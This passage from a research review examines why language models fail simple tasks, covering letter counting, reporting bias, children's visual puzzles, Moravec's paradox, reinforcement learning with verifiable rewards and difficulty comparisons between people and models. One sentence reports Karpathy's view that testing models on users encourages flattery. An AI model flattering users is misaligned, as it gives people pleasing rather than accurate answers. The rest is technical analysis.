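| How often does a letter occur? | "s" in "mississippi": 4 | 89.5 | 77.3 |
| How many different letters are there? | "balloon": 5 | 65.5 | 48.0 |
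| Where does a letter first occur? | "e" in "cheese": 2 | 64.7 | 43.6 |
| Where does a letter last occur? | "n" in "cinnamon": 7 | 63.1 | 32.4 |

Counting one letter was the easiest task, but the scores probably overstate the models' ability to count. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model could do fairly well by answering "one" by default. Mistral-7B, a small model, scored 71.7% on this task and only 15.9% on finding a letter's last position. The position questions number the first letter 0, as programmers do. Many other people would get this wrong, and Uzan and Pinter did not test people.

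They then found almost no correlation (0.009) between GPT-4o's accuracy at counting a letter and the number of tokens in the word. The correlation between accuracy and the correct answer was −0.340, so GPT-4o tended to make more mistakes when the letter occurred more often. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) reached a similar conclusion. The models it tested could recognise which letters a word contained, but most could not correctly count the letters in words where a letter appeared more than twice. Word frequency had no significant effect, much as the probability of the input had little effect in the cipher experiments.

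Tokens had a clearer effect on finding a letter's position. GPT-4o did worse when the letter was inside a longer token, with a correlation of −0.245 for first occurrences. This makes sense if a model roughly encodes which letters a token contains but encodes their order less accurately.

Tokens could still contribute to counting errors despite the near-zero correlation. Every word reached every model as tokens, so Uzan and Pinter could compare one way of splitting words with another, but not tokens with letters. Counting seems to be hard for two reasons. The input hides the letters, and the model has difficulty keeping a tally without writing anything down, even when it can identify what to count. Spelling the word out first should help with both, because each letter then becomes a separate token in the text that the model is continuing.

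If the input is the problem, a model that reads single characters should do better whatever its training objective, and a model trained to fill in blanks should still do poorly if it reads the same tokens. An explanation based on next-token prediction gives no reason to expect either result.

The scores in *CharBench* don't measure how well the best systems of 2026 perform. The newest models it tests, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, came out in December 2024. Uzan and Pinter also had to leave out some leading models because they needed to know exactly how each model splits words, which several companies don't reveal. A reasoning model can spell the word before counting its letters, and a model with a code interpreter can count them with a program.

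### What people leave out

Writers rarely point out that "strawberry" has three r's, since the reader can see them, and they leave out much else that everyone can see. Grice, a philosopher of language, described this habit as a maxim of conversation that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The result is reporting bias, a mismatch between how often things happen and how often people mention them.

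Gordon and Van Durme studied this in 2013 by counting sequences of words in text. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) cites their example that motorcycles may crash more often than planes, but news reports mention plane crashes far more. A system that estimated the danger of travel from word counts would be badly wrong. *The World of an Octopus* (2021), which tests what language models learn about colour, adds that Gordon and Van Durme found the problem particularly relevant to internet text.

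Accurate prediction can itself give a language model the wrong belief. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when writers finish the sentence "The banana was" with a colour, they write "green" 40% of the time, "brown" 35% and "yellow" 25%, because they rarely bother to mention that a banana is yellow. The best possible predictor of this text will give "yellow" a probability of 0.25. As training lowers the loss on this sentence, the model's probabilities get closer to how often people write each colour, which makes them a less accurate guide to what bananas look like.

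According to the loss-weighting argument from the start of the report, a model lacks a skill because its loss is still above the minimum, so more training should help. Reporting bias, by contrast, can remain even at the minimum loss. It should also affect any model trained on the same text, including one that fills in blanks, and it should be worst for facts so obvious that nobody states them.

*The World of an Octopus* divided objects into those that usually have one colour, those that have two to four, and those that can be any colour. It found that writers mentioned colour less often for objects with one typical colour. On most measures, the colours in the text also matched the true colours less well for these objects than for the others, even though a child would find their colours easiest to name. The paper criticises an earlier test for taking its correct answers from phrases in Wikipedia,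 which have the same bias.

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) note in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that earlier studies repeatedly found that small models such as GPT-2 exaggerate the bias in their training text. They asked two much larger models, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias without seeing pictures.

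People who write "Bananas are usually" mean to state the obvious, while people who write "The banana was" often don't. Picture books, encyclopaedias and language courses contain many sentences of the first kind, and a large model can learn to rely on them when someone asks a direct question. Sutskever's point that a text-only model can learn how colours relate to one another depends on the same sort of evidence.

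Colour is an easy case, though, because one word can report it, whereas no short sentence describes the exact course of a tangled rope. *Visual Commonsense* mentions a study that found reporting bias in people's descriptions of images too, so adding captioned pictures to the training data may not supply everything that ordinary text omits. A caption might mention a rope on a beach but is unlikely to specify which strand goes over which.

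### Puzzles that children can solve

Many current models accept pictures as well as text. A network called a visual encoder turns the picture into a fixed sequence of visual tokens, which are lists of numbers. The language model then processes these together with the question. Researchers have repeatedly found that such models fail at questions most people find trivial. One early test was BlindTest, from the 2024 paper *Vision language models are blind*. Zhang, Tao and colleagues write in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) that BlindTest's questions are so simple that a sighted person never gets them wrong.

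*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 questions based on textbooks for children under 12 and on standard tests of visual development. Some ask which of several shapes fits a gap, and others require following a line through a tangle, counting stacked blocks, or continuing a pattern. ClockBench tests whether models can read clocks with hands. ActiveVision, by Zhang and colleagues, has 85 questions about realistic pictures. To answer them, people have to keep looking back at the image, for example to count the closed loops in a heap of rope. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, collected 2,876 questions on tasks ranging from counting to reading labels, and kept only those that three people had each answered correctly.

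The table shows the best results, as percentages. "With code" means that the model could write and run programs to analyse the picture.

| Test | People | Best model on its own | Best model with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 94.1 | 49.7 (Gemini 3 Pro, January 2026) | 90.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| ClockBench | 90.1 | 50.6 (GPT-5.4, April 2026) | – |
| ActiveVision | 96.1 | 10.6 (GPT-5.5, July 2026) | 50.6 (Claude Fable 5) |
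| HumanSightBench | 100, by selection | 65.6 (GPT-6 Astra, November 2026) | – |

When Chen and colleagues published BabyVision, Gemini 3 Pro scored 20.5% on counting the blocks in a three-dimensional stack, including hidden ones, while the adults got every question right. The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than that but was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. These comparisons are only approximate because there were so few questions and the children all came from one school.

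The gap then closed quickly, at least for models with tools. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description of its model, includes BabyVision scores for several systems that could use Python. ProPakistani reproduces scores of 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Kimi K3. Moonshot AI reported these figures itself, and they come from a different set-up than the 49.7%, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to better vision and how much to the use of Python.

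Models also got a good deal better at reading clocks. The top score on ClockBench was 13.3% when the benchmark appeared in 2025, according to The Decoder. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that it had risen to 50.6% by April 2026. That is still far below the 90.1% that people score.

ActiveVision suggests that this progress has not yet become a general ability to see. With code, Claude Fable 5 scored close to people on BabyVision but solved only half of ActiveVision, and without code it solved 3.5% of ActiveVision. Code helped most when the model could turn the question into a measurement, such as whether two outlines match. It helped much less with following a path, and none of the three systems that used code ever counted the rope loops correctly. These systems took 12 to 15 minutes per question,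 while people took about half a minute. ActiveVision has only five questions of each kind, and its human scores come from three people, but the difference between 96.1% and 10.6% is far too large for these small samples to explain.

Su and colleagues counted a HumanSightBench question as solved if any of a model's three attempts was right, which raises the scores. They also removed questions that models already answered reliably, which makes the remaining ones harder than a typical sample of visual questions. The differences between categories are therefore more informative than the total score. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on distinguishing fine details but 27.5% on counting, and no other model did better at counting.

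### The encoder or the language model

A model might fail these tests because its visual encoder discards details before they reach the language model, or because the language model fails to find or use details that are present in the visual tokens. Knowing which would help developers decide what to fix, but the tests above mostly measure final answers, and Su and colleagues say that failures on theirs do not establish the cause.

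There is some evidence that encoders have caused mistakes. Su and colleagues describe an earlier test, MMVP, that identified visual patterns that widely used encoders had difficulty representing. Zhang and colleagues report that current models have largely mastered MMVP and similar tests, so this weakness can't account for all the remaining mistakes.

Longer reasoning hardly helps, though it should if the visual tokens contained the answer and the language model only needed more time to work it out. Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, which increased the cost of each question nearly a hundredfold, and its score rose from 2.4% to 10.6%. At the lowest setting, it scored the same 2.4% without the picture. On ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a published ranking, the ordinary version of one Qwen model scored 39.4% and the version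 trained to reason scored 14.4%. These results suggest that the problem lies in getting the right information out of the picture, but they don't show whether the encoder discards that information or the language model attends to the wrong part of the picture.

Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that the loss occurs when the model translates shapes into words. In one of their examples, Gemini 3 Pro had to find the piece that fitted a gap. It described the candidates as having a "shoulder" or a narrow "neck" and chose the wrong one, whereas a person would compare the outlines. If translation into words causes the loss, a model that answers by drawing might do better. Chen and colleagues tried this with image generators, and the best scored 18.3% overall and 0% on mazes. These results don't support the explanation, but they aren't strong evidence against it either, because the generators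 were different models and, as the earlier comparisons of drawing and judging found, they may fail to draw what they have correctly worked out.

Mistakes in the models' use of code are harder to explain by a lack of words. Claude Code turned a picture of one maze into a simplified black-and-white image, in which a shadow on a hedge became an opening. The program then found a route through the hedge, and the model accepted it. The model could have compared the route with the original picture, and Zhang and colleagues think a person would have noticed the mistake at a glance.

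Researchers could separate the two possibilities by training a simple classifier to count the loops from the encoder's output. If the classifier got the number right while the full model got it wrong, the error would come from the language model. Researchers could also give the language model the exact coordinates of the ropes as text, which are available because Zhang and colleagues generated every picture from a known geometric design. If the picture input is the problem, the model should then do much better, while an explanation based on next-token prediction gives no particular reason to expect a large improvement.

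Zhang and colleagues found that models asked to follow a path typically lost it within the first one or two steps. None of the written routes in their three path-following tests was completely correct. If small errors had accumulated as the models wrote their answers, the models should usually have started along the right path and gone wrong later.

### Moravec's paradox

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec described a similar contrast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it was easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. The idea that machines find easy what people find hard, and vice versa, is now called Moravec's paradox.

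His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and the human brain has inherited large, highly developed systems for both, so we do them without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and we are still bad at it. On this account, how hard a task feels reflects how well evolution has prepared us for it and is a poor measure of how much computation it requires.

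In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from January 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Testing it would require a fair sample of tasks and a measure of how hard each one is for people and for machines. He argues that researchers have concentrated on two of the four possible combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines.

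| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging how bright a picture is, playing noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting share prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Every day, programmers solve tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and nobody writes papers about them. Few researchers work on tasks that are hard for both, because there is little hope of progress. Suppose there were 100 tasks in each of four groups: easy for both, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines. We couldn't then predict from a task being hard for people whether it was hard for machines. But if we ignored the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the remaining 200 would all fit the paradox.

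The same selection affects the visual tests. Su and colleagues kept questions that people could answer and dropped those that models had mastered, so HumanSightBench could not have shown that the same things are easy for people and models. But Narayanan objects to the general rule, and individual failures can still be informative. A model that writes good software but can't follow a rope combines abilities in a way we wouldn't expect in a person, however many other tasks are easy for both.

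Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked in small worlds with fixed rules, such as stacking blocks, and broke down outside them. Reasoning about the real world needs common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines. Abstract thought may therefore be inseparable from the older abilities it builds on. Predictions based on the paradox have also been poor. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of something machines couldn't do until deep learning produced a sudden improvement around 2012.

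If Moravec was right, machines should have trouble with perception however they learn, including the machines of the 1980s, which were not trained to predict tokens. His explanation therefore has an advantage over the next-token one for tasks such as tracing a line or telling two shapes apart. But several of the failures in this section involve skills too recent to have evolved. People have been writing for only a few thousand years and reading clock faces for a few hundred. Children learn to count the letters in a word or tell the time by being taught, usually with the word or the clock in front of them.

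## What reinforcement learning changes

Children learn to tell the time by trying and being told whether they were right. Base models get no such practice, but most of the models people now use do. After next-token training, developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

The program gives the model a problem, has it write several answers and scores each one. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several kinds of checker, including programs that compare an answer with a known solution, tests that run code, and proof checkers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calling this method the major new stage of training in 2025.

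The reward depends on the whole answer, so tokens no longer count equally. In the story about the two sisters, the thief's name accounted for about 0.035% of the loss, but if the question is who took the money, the whole reward depends on that name. The model also learns from text it has written instead of from true preceding tokens. In a path-star graph, for example, it would get no reward if its first step were wrong.

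### Reweighting the base model's answers

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point. Let q(y) be the probability that the base model gives to an answer y, p(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from q, and β sets how much that distance costs. (Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, give the same objective but write the weight as 1/β.)

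Raising p(y) slightly changes the total at a rate of r(y) − β ln[p(y)/q(y)] − β. At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every answer. Otherwise, moving a little probability from an answer with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would increase the total. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal result of training is therefore the base model's own distribution, with each answer multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward.

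Suppose the base model gives the only right answer to a problem a probability of 0.001 and the most likely wrong answer a probability of 0.2. The right answer gets a reward of 1, and any wrong answer gets 0.

| Model | Factor for a right answer | Right answer | Favourite wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.1% | 20% |
| Trained, β = 0.25 | 54.6 | 5.2% | 19.0% |
| Trained, β = 0.1 | 22,026 | 95.7% | 0.9% |

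In the base model, the wrong answer was 200 times as likely as the right one. With β at 0.25, the wrong answer is still 3.7 times as likely, but with β at 0.1, the right answer is 110 times as likely as the wrong one. The two are equally likely when β is about 0.19.

On a second problem, the base model might already give the right answer 10% of the time. With β at 0.25, that would rise to 86%, so the gap between the two problems would grow from about 10 percentage points to 81. With β at 0.1, the gap would shrink to about 4 points. Reinforcement learning can therefore widen the gap between likely and unlikely answers before narrowing it. This may partly explain why o1 was still sensitive to the probability of the answer.

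Many recent methods weaken or drop the penalty. ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs, keeps it but periodically replaces the base model in the formula with the current model, so the factors from each round multiply. Two complete rounds with β at 0.25 would multiply the right answer's odds by 54.6 twice, which puts it ahead by about 15 to 1. DAPO and Oat-Zero, also from 2025, have no penalty. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) also omitted it when they compared six training algorithms in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Without a penalty, all models that always answer correctly are equally good, regardless of the base model's probabilities.

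The base model still matters, because training can reward only the answers that the model happens to write. In GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the experiments below, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer gets the score

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one answer in a group of eight is right, it scores about +2.65 and the others score about −0.38 each. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the reward then gives the model nothing to learn from. An answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight, so the right answer in the example might seldom be rewarded even without a penalty.

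### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable. Much of the dispute concerns a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.001, this is 0.1% for one attempt, 23% for 256 and 64% for 1,024. In practice, researchers generate n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate how likely a random selection of k answers is to include one of them:

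pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. They conclude that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some of them.

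One-attempt accuracy can rise while coverage falls because accuracy is the average success rate across problems, while coverage is the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 10% of the time, then after training always solve the first and never the second. Its one-attempt accuracy would rise from 10% to 50%, but its pass@256 would fall from almost 100% to 50%.

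Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that longer training does expand what a model can solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues, four of whom also worked on *ProRL*, later tested its models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these differences must be due to luck, since either model can miss a question that it solves only once in several thousand attempts, but luck alone would not make losses outnumber gains by more than three to one.

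In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on 120 AIME problems. The table compares their results with some of the others.

| Model and test | One attempt, before → after (%) | Many attempts, before → after (%) | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, new competition problems (Yue and colleagues) | 10.2 → 28.3 | 69.1 → 63.9 | 256 |
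| Qwen3-4B, AIME (Zhang, Lu and colleagues) | 10.3 → 19.8 | 61.6 → 61.4 | 256 |
| ProRL, hard graph colouring (Wu, Xuan and colleagues) | 12 → 96 | 100 → 100 | 2,048 |
| ProRL, counting legs (Wu, Xuan and colleagues) | 4 → 28 | 40 → 30 | 1,024 |

ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts on a few tasks, including another kind of graph colouring. A small replication in *What Broke & Why* (2026) got the more usual result. One-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

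Lucky guesses inflate pass@k, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. So Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the problems the models rarely got right. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found a sound solution for 5 of the base model's 6 problems and 4 of the trained model's 6. Guessing is much less likely to succeed when a program has to pass a set of tests, and coverage followed the same pattern there.

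The high pass@256 scores don't show that base models can solve these problems in the everyday sense. A teacher wouldn't say a student could solve a problem if she got it right once in 256 attempts and couldn't tell which attempt was right. Reliability may be most of what people mean by ability, even if researchers treat the two as separate.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use arithmetic to make a related argument. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Raising each step to 70% increases this to about 17% (0.7⁵). The training has only improved steps the model could already do, but the model now sometimes solves a problem it almost never solved before.

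Wang and colleagues tested this on four invented algebraic systems, whose rules the models could not have seen in ordinary text. The models practised only single operations and then had to solve problems with two to five operations. They report that the models began to solve problems they could not solve before. The success rate on a longer problem closely followed the product of the success rates on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

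Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many failed attempts are taken to show that a model lacks it. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if it never succeeds in a large sample, such as 128 attempts. But if the model had a 0.0024 probability of success per attempt, it would solve about 27% of such problems at least once in 128 attempts, and 92% in 1,024. Yue and colleagues would then say that the model could already produce the solutions before training. Both groups describe training that makes rare successes common, so they agree more than their conclusions suggest.

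### How little of the text changes

If the training only made a model's most probable answers more probable, a program could get the same benefit without training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested this by raising the base model's probabilities to the fourth power and sampling from the result. In the earlier example, that would increase the wrong answer's lead from 200 to 1 to 1.6 billion to 1. Unlike a reward, this sharpening cannot promote an answer that was unlikely under the base model. The method helped a little on easier problems, perhaps because the most probable answer was often right, but it brought no consistent gain on AIME.

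Next, they had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the improvement in one-attempt accuracy. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did in this set-up, recovered 35%.

Reinforcement learning changes more than 4% of what a model does, because each borrowed token affects everything the base model writes afterwards. The answers also became almost twice as long. The choice of token mattered too. Most of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only a few were words like "Wait", which often introduces a check. Adding "Wait" is evidently not enough to make the base model check its work where a check is needed, since its accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5% when the researchers forced it to write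 the word at fixed points.

The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. So some of the trained model's choices help on problems that it fails to solve itself, and its own pass@256 understates what it has learned. The mixture's lead over the base model, which solved 61.6%, was similar but could be due to chance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues do not conclude that reinforcement learning created new lines of reasoning, because the mixture combines two models and a limited number of attempts cannot show everything a model could write.

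### Skills that follow the reward

If reinforcement learning greatly improves performance on the tasks that developers reward, today's uneven skills may depend less on what is common in text than on what a program can check. Karpathy developed this account in late 2025. In a passage that Willison quotes, Karpathy calls language models "ghosts" rather than animals, because they come from imitating what people have put on the internet and not from evolution.

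In *The space of minds*, Karpathy describes imitation as the base to which developers add everything else. Reinforcement learning then shapes a model around particular kinds of problem, and tests on users favour models that people like, which he thinks encourages flattery. Evolution favours general competence because an animal that fails at any one of many tasks may die. A model faces no comparable penalty for failing to count the r's in "strawberry", so its abilities can stay much more uneven than an animal's.

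In another passage quoted by Willison, Karpathy calls verifiability the feature of a task that best predicts whether a model will do it well. A task suits this kind of training if the model can start again after a failure, make many attempts efficiently, and have a program score each one. Competition mathematics and programming meet all three conditions. Judging whether a eulogy is moving meets at most the first two. This would explain why a model might write difficult software but give poor advice about a quarrel between friends, even though the internet contains a great deal of writing about quarrels.

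Counting letters is a problem for the simplest version of this account. A one-line program can check the answer, and developers could generate millions of examples. The same is true of the tangled ropes in ActiveVision, since a program drew them from known coordinates. Checkable answers make a skill trainable, but developers must also choose to train it, and the model must be able to get the relevant information from its input. In a 2026 talk quoted by Dubach in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy allows for the developers' choices: "If you're in the circuits that were part of the RL, you fly."

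This makes the account more plausible but harder to test from outside, because companies rarely publish a full list of the tasks they reward. Without such a list, anyone can explain a strength after the fact by saying the company trained for it, and a weakness by saying it didn't. Karpathy's own example in the talk is the large improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he attributes to the data the developers chose. Because this is an effect of training data, it supports the explanation from text at least as well as the one from rewards.

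### Separating the two accounts

A model and its base version have learned from the same original text, so if one is much better at a task, the frequency of that task in the text cannot be the reason. In Yue and colleagues' training run, the base model scored about 10% on both the 2,000 problems used for training and 821 others from the same collection. The table shows one-attempt accuracy as training continued.

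| Training steps | Practised problems (%) | New problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 |

Early on, practice helped equally with both sets, so the model had learned something that transferred. Part of that may have been how to format an answer, since base models often get this wrong. After step 150, nearly all the improvement was on the problems it had practised. The two sets were equally hard for the base model, so the final gap of 14 points must come mostly from the rewards. A person who had practised 2,000 competition problems would also do better on those than on new ones, but we would expect further practice to keep improving her mathematics in general.

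Wang and colleagues found that training raised the average reward but made the models worse at some problems, including a few single operations. Text frequency cannot explain this decline either. They attribute it to the objective, which counts only the average, so training can improve a common skill even if a rare one gets worse as a result. This explanation has the same form as the loss-weighting argument, but the weights come from the mix of training problems instead of the number of tokens.

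The text account better explains which problems a model can solve at all. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. They then added a little new text. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of what the model could solve, trained it on another model's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then used reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. The worked solutions seem to have made some right answers probable enough to earn a reward.

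In the comparison by Yue and colleagues, training on a stronger model's written reasoning, called distillation, also raised coverage well above the base model's. Distillation is still next-token prediction, but on different text. Wu, Xuan and colleagues started from one model and used the same set of problems to compare reinforcement learning with next-token training on solutions. On a test of scientific questions, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but next-token training scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%). So the next-token objective does not itself set the limits of what a model can reach, and better text can extend them.

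The reweighting formula has room for both accounts. Taking logarithms gives

ln p(y) = ln q(y) + r(y)/β − ln Z

The first term on the right comes mainly from the text and the second from the reward. Uneven skills could come from either. A large enough reward can outweigh a low starting probability if the model ever finds the right answer. These experiments mostly used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and modest training runs. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy attributes most of that year's progress to much longer reinforcement learning runs at the large companies, so the second term may matter more in their systems.

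None of these studies independently varied how often a task appears in text and how it is rewarded. Researchers could do this easily with shift ciphers. They could reward a base model for decoding rot-2 but not rot-13, then compare it with the original on both ciphers, using likely and unlikely messages. If rewards determine which skills a model has, it should become better at rot-2 than at rot-13, although rot-13 is far more common online. If the training text still influences the model, it should decode news reports in rot-2 more accurately than shuffled words.

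## Do people and models find the same tasks hard?

GPT-4 could decode a news sentence in rot-13 about half the time but hardly ever in rot-2, though the two ciphers are equally simple. This example shows that different tasks can be hard for people and models, but not how often this happens. To find that out, researchers take hundreds or thousands of test items, measure how hard each one is for people and for models, and compare the two rankings.

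### Comparing two orders of difficulty

The simplest measure of how hard an item is for people is the share who get it wrong. This is misleading if only strong students attempted it. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, avoids the problem by estimating each person's ability and each item's difficulty together. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

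Here θ is the person's ability and b is the item's human difficulty score. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty score has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and someone whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Researchers can fit the same formula to the answers of many models, treating each model as a test-taker. They can also run one model several times on each item and use its success rate.

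Difficulty scores and success rates have different units, so most studies compare ranks. For n items without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. The numbers in this example are invented, and rank 1 is the easiest.

| Task | Human difficulty score | Model's success rate | Rank for people | Rank for the model | d² |
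|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a line through a tangle | −2 | 30% | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Add up a bill | −1 | 98% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Name a capital city | 0 | 95% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Translate a contract | 1 | 90% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Solve a competition problem | 2 | 70% | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squares add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. People and the model agree about the order of the last four tasks, so the tangle alone lowers the correlation from 1 to 0. Among thousands of items, one such exception would barely change the correlation. A low correlation in a large study therefore means that disagreement is widespread, but there can still be a few glaring failures when the correlation is high.

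The correlation can also fall just because a model improves, through a ceiling effect. If we leave out the tangle, a better model might always succeed at the bill, the capital and the contract, and solve the competition problem 90% of the time. Three tasks would then tie for easiest, and the correlation would drop from 1 to 0.77, even though no task that people find easy had become hard for the model.

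### Competition problems and a possible ceiling

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, American mathematics competitions for schools. The human difficulty scores came from the results of students who took the competitions. The main model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high settings for how much it reasons.

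Lugoloobi and colleagues measured indirectly how hard GPT-OSS finds a problem. Just before the model starts to write, its activations, the network's internal numbers, reflect the problem it has read. The researchers trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to predict from these numbers whether the model would succeed. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the human difficulty scores was about 0.65 at low reasoning effort and about 0.45 at high effort. They conclude that human and model difficulty diverge as a model reasons more.

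GPT-OSS also solved far more of the problems at high effort, so a ceiling effect is an obvious alternative explanation. If p is the share of problems solved, the rank correlation between a finely graded difficulty score and the outcome (solved or failed) can be at most √(3p(1 − p)). It reaches that maximum when every failed problem is harder than every solved one. In the table, a problem counts as solved if the most common of five answers was right.

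| Reasoning effort | Problems solved (%) | Highest possible correlation with the outcome | Probe's correlation with the success rate | Chance that the probe rates a failed problem as harder than a solved one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60.3 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 79.3 |
| Medium | 77.8 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 73.5 |
| High | 83.7 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 69.1 |

The limit in the third column doesn't apply directly to the fall from 0.65 to 0.45, because the probe gives graded predictions that rarely tie. But a high success rate also leaves the probe fewer failures to learn from. If the 640 problems it trained on were typical of the rest, they would include about 254 failures at low effort and 104 at high effort. The probe's correlation with the model's actual success rate fell by about 31%, and so did its correlation with human difficulty. A weaker probe could therefore account for all of the reported divergence.

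The last column is a better guide because the share of problems solved doesn't distort it. It gives the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen failed problem as harder than a randomly chosen solved one. Guessing would give 50%. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that human difficulty scores did worse than the probe on this measure at every setting. At high effort, then, those scores rated the failed problem as harder less than about 69% of the time. The ceiling can't explain why the relationship is loose, though luck in the five attempts may explain part of it. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that students and GPT-OSS find different problems hard, but weak evidence that reasoning increases the difference.

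The activations also contained much information about what people find hard. A second probe, trained to predict the human scores, reached a correlation of at least 0.83 at every setting. GPT-OSS wrote more on problems that students found difficult, even when it could solve them reliably, much as students spend longer on harder questions.

### Exams and ratings

A model may not be able to report such information when asked. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 20 models to rate the difficulty of exam questions, given the right answers. The questions came from the American medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the two halves of the SAT, an American university entrance test. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with students' actual difficulty, with 0.41 for SAT mathematics and only 0.13 for the medical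 exam. GPT-4.1 had the highest average, 0.44, compared with 0.34 for the newer GPT-5. The models' ratings were closer to one another than to the students' actual difficulty.

Li, Chen and colleagues also had the models take the exams, and estimated each question's difficulty from which models got it right. These estimates matched the difficulty for students even less well than the ratings did, and many questions that students found hard were trivial for the models. A ceiling effect is likely here as well, because when most models get nearly every question right, their results can't separate the questions finely by difficulty. For the SAT, the human measure also had only three levels.

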